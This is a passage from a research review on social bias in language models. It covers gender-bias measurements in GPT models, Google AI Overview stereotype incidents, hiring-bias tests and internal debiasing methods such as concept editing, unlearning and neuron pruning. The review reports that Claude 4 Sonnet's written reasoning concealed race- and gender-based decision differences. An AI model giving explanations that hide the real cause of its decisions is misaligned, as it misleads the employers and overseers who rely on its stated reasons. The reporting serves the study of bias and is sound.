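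The episode inspired *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024), which looks for similar errors in text. Fulgu and Capraro wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a young child, such as "I want to be a nurse wen I grow up!" and the same sentence about a firefighter. They asked three OpenAI models to imagine the writer of each sentence ten times. Their index measures how often the imagined gender departs from the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The last two columns of the table give the average imagined gender for two sentences, where 1 is a girl and 0 is a boy.

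| Model | Index, feminine sentences | Index, masculine sentences | Future firefighter | Favourite colour is blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The models readily placed girls in masculine roles but almost never placed boys in feminine ones. Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable, because plenty of girls like blue and fewer boys have long braided hair. But that cannot explain why GPT-3.5 named a girl in nine out of ten replies to a child's sentence about drawing a self-portrait as a boy. GPT-4 made no errors on that sentence, but GPT-4o again usually named a girl.

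Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 how strongly it agreed that various acts would be acceptable if they prevented a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Abusing a woman scored 1.0 and abusing a man 4.2. For torture, a more severe act, the scores were 4.3 for a woman and 4.7 for a man, a difference that could be due to chance. In a more detailed story, GPT-4 gave an average of 6.4 when a woman used violence against a man and 1.8 when a man used it against a woman. But when asked to rank the acts by how wrong they were, GPT-4 did not distinguish between male and female victims.

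They attribute the pattern to fine-tuning that focused on women's inclusion and on violence against women. They argue that if GPT-4 had absorbed a protective attitude to women from its training text, the attitude should also have affected its answers about torture. GPT-3.5 sometimes cited "diversity" when they questioned its choices. This evidence is indirect, because a model's explanation of its output may not describe the real cause, and they did not test a base model.

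### Gemini in August 2026

Google's next widely reported problem was an ordinary stereotype rather than an over-correction. For *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) searched Google for "I'm alone with an African". The AI-written summary above the results said being alone with someone was a concern only if the user felt threatened, but also suggested leaving the area or calling the emergency services.

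Other users found that the advice depended on the group. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) describes the contrast that caused the controversy in France, and Imperatrice's *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* (2026) reports it for both the Gemini chatbot and Google's AI search mode. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (2026), Mitra, who researches information retrieval, reproduced the alarming answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". He expects the answers to vary with the user's location and the time of the search. These reports describe individual searches, so they do not show how often the problem occurred.

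Fraga (2026) reports in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades* that Google corrected the answers within days. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), an article written by AI agents, adds that the same searches then produced neutral replies asking for more context. It also mentions similar behaviour from ChatGPT and Claude in some set-ups.

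The correction may have been incomplete. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that Google's summaries suggested that a user with a Belarusian have a pleasant time, but told a user with an Avar, a member of a Caucasus ethnic group, to assess the threat and find a busy place. Life.ru is a state-funded Russian outlet, and no second source supports its report.

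Newer models do not consistently behave better. The asymmetry that Fulgu and Capraro measured had halved by GPT-4o. But LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) links the August episode to the harmful associations that *StereoTales* found in models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Fixable errors or a limit of the method

One view is that these errors are side effects that developers can fix once they know about them. Raghavan's explanation implies this, because exceptions for historical requests would have prevented the pictures of Nazis. Sun and colleagues needed only 431 examples to reduce both kinds of bias they measured. Preference training on gender also reduced other biases in *BiasFreeBench*, so developers may not have to find and correct every stereotype separately.

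The opposing view is that such errors follow from training a model on its visible answers. Developers can reward only the answers they examine, and the loss does not distinguish between removing an association and learning when to suppress it. A model trained this way may be cautious only when a prompt contains a cue, such as an explicit mention of race. It may also apply the rewarded behaviour too widely, as Gemini did when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. On this view, each correction covers only the cases people have noticed, and the association reappears in others.

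The two views imply different results for prompts that were not part of a correction. If the August errors were an isolated fault, Google's repair should also have covered nationalities that nobody had complained about. Life.ru's report suggests that it did not, but the report is also consistent with a repair that had not yet reached Russian-language searches. Sun and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence from inside models. The association remained available after post-training and reappeared when the model interpreted "black" as a colour. But their remedy was also a form of fine-tuning on answers, and it changed how the model represented the ambiguous words. Training on answers can therefore change a model's internal representations as well as its answers, provided that the developer knows which situations to include.

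## Editing the internals of large language models

Besides training a model on fair answers, a developer with access to its weights can change its representations while it runs, switch off some of its parts, or train it to forget particular text. Researchers have tested such interventions on hiring decisions, where instructing models to be fair proved unreliable.

### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring

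In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest different races and genders, and compared the interview rates. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which forbade discrimination either in favour of or against historically disadvantaged groups.

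In a simple version of the test, the instructions kept racial gaps to about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

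The gaps were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give reasons before they answered, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were the cause, but the gap was about as large after they deleted them.

Removing names would not solve the problem, because models can infer race from other details. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. These colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so race may not explain the whole gap.

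The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet made a different decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. One résumé described a long IT career in the military. The model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills, but rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Neither explanation alone would have given an employer reason to suspect bias.

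### Moving representations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then used a method called affine concept editing on four open models. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on synthetic texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the representations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
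3. Find where the two averages lie along u, and call the midpoint between them b.
4. When the model reads a new application, move every representation v along u until it reaches b.

The last step uses this formula:

new representation = v − (v · u − b) × u

In a made-up example with two numbers per representation, the group averages are (28, 24) and (16, 18), and the standard deviations are 4 and 1.5. The difference between the averages is (12, 6). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and scaling this to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 36 and 24 along this direction, so the midpoint is 30. A new representation of (23, 24) lies at 33, so the edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (21.2, 21.6). The edit moves every representation to 30 along this direction, so later layers can no longer use it to distinguish the groups.

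A simpler edit sets the position along the direction to zero, as hard debiasing does with word vectors. In the example, this would move the representation by 33, to a position that neither group normally occupies, whereas moving it to the midpoint changes it by only 3. Setting the position to zero worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its representations contain exceptionally large numbers.

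Unlike LEACE, this edit does not guarantee linear guardedness, because dividing by the standard deviations tilts u away from the difference between the averages. In the example, the edited averages are (24.4, 19.2) and (19.6, 22.8). Both lie at 30 along u, but a linear probe could still separate them along another direction. Karvonen and Marks judged the edit by its effect on hiring decisions, not by whether a probe could still detect race.

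### What the edit achieved and cost

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case and less than 1 point in most. It also worked on the résumés that revealed race only through a college, although the researchers had computed the directions from texts that did not rely on colleges. This supports their view that the models were inferring race from the college names.

The table shows the effect on scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the share of all candidates the models chose to interview in a realistic setting.

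| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General knowledge scores fell by less than 0.5 points for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks attribute the change in interview rates mainly to the correction of the bias. But closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower one would raise the average by only 6 points. Gemma-3 12B's average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone. In the simple tests, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

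They did not test whether the edited models still chose the best-qualified candidates. They also used prompts without detailed job descriptions and compared only two races and two genders.

### Hiring bias in newer models

All the models in these tests date from mid-2025 or earlier. No other group appears to have published a replication of the edit, but later studies have measured hiring bias again. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. Models released since 2024 either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black candidates by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

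These results show bias in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks found, but with smaller gaps, possibly because the prompts specified the employer and location but did not describe the company's culture or demand a highly selective decision. A fair result in this test therefore does not show how GPT-5.4-mini would behave with the longer prompts of a real hiring system.

The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Part of the difference came from wording, since the researchers had added adjectives such as "decisive" to the male versions and "empathetic" to the female ones. Karvonen and Marks tested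 their edit only on interview decisions, so its effect on salary estimates is unknown.

### Removing features with a sparse autoencoder

Affine concept editing treats race as a single direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits a representation into many features, so that a researcher can remove some and keep others. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to closely match each representation with a sum of only a few features from a list of thousands. As a result, many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language.

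Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B to see whether they could remove stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising race and gender from names. In each test, the model received eight names or professions and wrote a label, such as a race, beside each one. The researchers selected 100 features per layer, either by attribution (those with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the answer) or by correlation (those whose activity most closely tracked a particular group), and set them to zero.

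They measured stereotyping with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's labels match a reference distribution:

divergence = sum over groups of share × ln(share ÷ reference share)

For gender and race, the reference distribution gives every group an equal share. If a model labels nurses as women 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) = 0.37. At 83%, it is 0.24, so the divergence can fall by about a third when the labels change fairly little.

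Removing the race features found by attribution in the name task lowered racial stereotyping about professions by 34.2% and accuracy at recognising race from names by 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and name recognition improved by 0.8%. However, removing only the features found by both attribution and correlation could raise racial stereotyping by more than 95%, and removing one set of correlation features lowered name recognition by 14.5% with little benefit.

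The averages also hide differences between professions. Removing the race features made the labels for engineers and sheriffs more even, but those for janitors and carpenters more skewed. Many of the removed features responded to formal or technical language rather than to explicit mentions of a group, which suggests the model was using it as a proxy for race.

In the education test, the model had to match each profession with a level of education, and its answers were compared with real US data. Removing the attribution features increased the measured bias by 75.5%, because the model then answered "bachelor's degree" for most professions, including counsellors, for whom it had previously favoured a master's. Removing the correlation features reduced the bias by 30.7% but slightly increased racial bias.

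These results depend on the reference, which is an equal split between men and women. By that standard, a model that reflects the true proportion of women among nurses counts as biased, and a model that labels professions at random scores perfectly. The name test makes it unlikely that the edited model was guessing at everything, but it cannot show whether the model had lost accurate knowledge of who works in each profession.

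### Unlearning stereotypes

Unlearning trains a finished model to reverse the effect of unwanted text. BiasUnlearn, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, does this with two training signals. The first lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences, such as the StereoSet sentence that says "our housekeeper is Mexican". For each one, the loss compares the model with a copy from before the training:

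forgetting loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + (new probability ÷ old probability)^β)

The developer chooses β. When β is 1, the loss starts at 1.39, falls to 0.81 when training halves the sentence's probability, and approaches zero as the probability does. The second signal comes from ordinary training on the anti-stereotypical version, "our housekeeper is American".

Because both signals push the model away from the stereotype, they can push it into the opposite bias. BiasUnlearn therefore adds some anti-stereotypical sentences to the set the model is trained to forget. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias falls below 50%, the method also swaps the two sets for that kind. Another penalty keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. When Liu and colleagues trained on the same data with DPO, the preference-training method, the score kept falling past 50% unless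 they stopped training at the right time.

Liu and colleagues compared BiasUnlearn with BiasEdit, an earlier method introduced in *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). BiasEdit trains small additional networks to calculate changes to some of a model's weights, using one loss to remove bias and another to preserve language ability. Xu, Xu and colleagues reported little or no effect on general abilities, but Liu and colleagues found large declines on newer models. The table shows stereotype scores on StereoSet, where the ideal is 50%, and the change in language modelling score in points.

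| Model | Original stereotype score | After BiasEdit | After BiasUnlearn | Language change, BiasEdit | Language change, BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.7% | 53.9% | 50.8% | −2.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3% | 54.2% | 50.6% | −3.1 | −0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | −26.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 45.2% | 51.7% | −13.6 | −1.4 |

(The paper prints the language changes for Mistral and Llama the other way round. The order here is the one that fits the combined scores it reports.)

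The retention signal did most to protect language ability. Without it, GPT-2 large had a language modelling score of 57.7% after 1,000 training steps, compared with 93.0% for the full method.

BiasUnlearn has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on other StereoSet sentences and adjusts whenever a score falls below 50%. A model can also score 50% without being neutral on each item, by strongly preferring the stereotype in half of them and the reverse in the other half. On the religion items of CrowS-Pairs, a more independent test, Llama 3's score fell from 74.3% to 52.4%. None of these tests measures how a model makes decisions about people.

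The older and simpler way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which raises the ordinary loss on the unwanted text. This loss has no upper limit, so training can keep damaging the model. *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) found that gradient ascent was usually among the best methods at removing biased answers to BBQ questions, but the worst at preserving reasoning. The paper's own method limits the damage by changing only the weights that biased examples affect most.

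### Switching off attention heads

A developer can switch off the parts of a model that seem to carry a stereotype, instead of changing weights throughout the model. *BiasGym*, by Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), looks for these parts among the attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

The method starts by making a stereotype stronger. The researchers add a new token to the model's vocabulary to stand for an invented country, then train only that token's vector on 500 short paragraphs about, for example, how people from this country are always late. They compare the model's answers about the invented country with its answers about real ones, find the attention heads that most favour the stereotypical answer, and set the output of those heads to zero. They then test the model on real countries, and another language model rates each answer from 0 (no stereotype)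 to 3 (a strong stereotype).

The full method also prompts the model to avoid stereotypes, so the fair baseline is the prompt alone. The last three columns of the table cover 45 stereotypes that were not used to choose the heads.

| Model | Original | Prompt alone | Prompt and heads off | New stereotypes: original | New: prompt alone | New: prompt and heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.28 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
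| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Most of the improvement came from the prompt. Switching off the heads usually reduced stereotypes a little further, but on Gemma it cancelled the prompt's benefit for the targeted stereotypes. Islam and colleagues suggest that Gemma had already had substantial safety training, and that this made the relevant heads harder to find. MMLU scores fell by no more than about 3 points on average, and the largest drop was about 8.

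### Removing neurons

A newer method works on individual neurons, the units inside a layer. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, gave small models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as job applications from a Christian and a Muslim. They scored each neuron by the average size of the change in its output, then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. This needs no further training and runs on an ordinary graphics card.

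Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.5% of its original scores on five tests of general ability after losing 5 or 20 of its 131,072 neurons. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable parts of the model. But removing so few neurons might have little effect on general tests regardless of which neurons a researcher chose.

Removing neurons had an erratic effect on bias. On ambiguous BBQ questions about religion, where zero means no bias, removing 5 neurons lowered the model's score from 5.3% to 3.7%, but removing 40 raised it to 6.7%. In a larger version of Llama, removing 20 neurons reversed the religious bias on questions that contained enough information to answer. In one story, a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man before one set of removals and asked to search him afterwards. The same removals made another story more hostile, with neighbours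 who "started to hate" a Latino family.

Martra and colleagues attribute this to their scoring method, which ignores the direction of each change. If one neuron pushes the model towards a stereotype by 2 and another pushes it away by 2, both get a score of 2, but removing the first reduces the bias and removing the second increases it. Martra and colleagues propose using prompts for which the biased answer is known in advance, so that the score can distinguish the two. They cite earlier work by Voria and colleagues that selected neurons in BERT by direction and consistently weakened the targeted stereotypes.

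### Whether edits work on new prompts

An edit is of little use if it works only on prompts like those used to create it. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from synthetic texts partly to test this, because Nguyen and Tan had reported poor results when they moved an edit for race from one prompt template to another. Their success on real résumés and college names is encouraging but limited to hiring. BiasGym's results on 45 new stereotypes are also encouraging, although the prompt again explains much of the improvement.

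Some edits can transfer between versions of a model. Liu, Liu and colleagues used BiasUnlearn to compute weight changes for the base version of Llama 3, then added them to the version trained to follow instructions. That version's stereotype score fell from 66.0% to 50.8%, while its language modelling score fell by only 1.2 points. This suggests that the associations form in pretraining and largely survive later training.

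Transfer between languages may be harder. Martra and colleagues repeated their search in Spanish and compared the most responsive 1% of neurons in the Llama models with the English lists. Only 13% to 20% of the neurons on either list were on both. An edit based on English prompts could therefore miss many of the neurons that matter in Spanish.

Further training may also restore what an edit removed. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased subjects such as Harry Potter from language models, then trained the models briefly on a few paragraphs about each one. With earlier erasure methods, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject returned to between 70% and 76% (guessing gives 25%). When the researchers also edited the vectors that represent individual words at the model's input, accuracy reached only 35%. They did not study stereotypes,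 but ordinary text often describes nurses as women, so a developer who fine-tunes an edited model on such text should test it again afterwards.

### Tasks that need race or gender

A general-purpose model sometimes needs information about race that a résumé screener does not, for example to recognise a racist comment, describe the history of segregation, or answer the kind of legal question in Wang and colleagues' tests of difference awareness. Affine concept editing could make these tasks harder because it moves every representation to the same point along the race direction. Karvonen and Marks did not test these tasks specifically. They aimed to neutralise race and gender in decisions, and they expect an edited model to keep many related associations, such as the one between nurses and caregiving.

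If an edit is made while the model runs, a developer can use it for résumé screening and switch it off for other tasks. BiasUnlearn changes the model's weights, so it affects every task unless the developer keeps a separate copy of the model. Removing selected features may be a compromise, because Gemma-2-9B could still recognise race from names after Shan and Mueller reduced its stereotypes this way. But they tested only a few simple tasks, and the approach failed on education.

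Even a successful edit can remove harmless facts. In one BiasGym test, Mistral-7B had to complete the sentence "People from Germany drink a lot of". The original model wrote "beer", which the rating model scored as a strong stereotype. The edited model replied with a general warning about stereotypes. This counts as a success in the test, but it would be a poor answer to someone who wanted to know what Germans drink.

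Hiding race from a model could also weaken its existing safeguards. Sun and colleagues took the opposite approach, reducing bias by making a model more sensitive to the racial meanings of "black" and "white". The two results are compatible if the biases have different causes. In the hiring tests, the models had to infer race from a name or college before they could favour anyone, so hiding race removed the bias. In Sun and colleagues' word tests, the model linked "black" with negative words even when it did not detect that race was involved. Hiding race there would leave the link in place and might keep the model's safeguards from activating.
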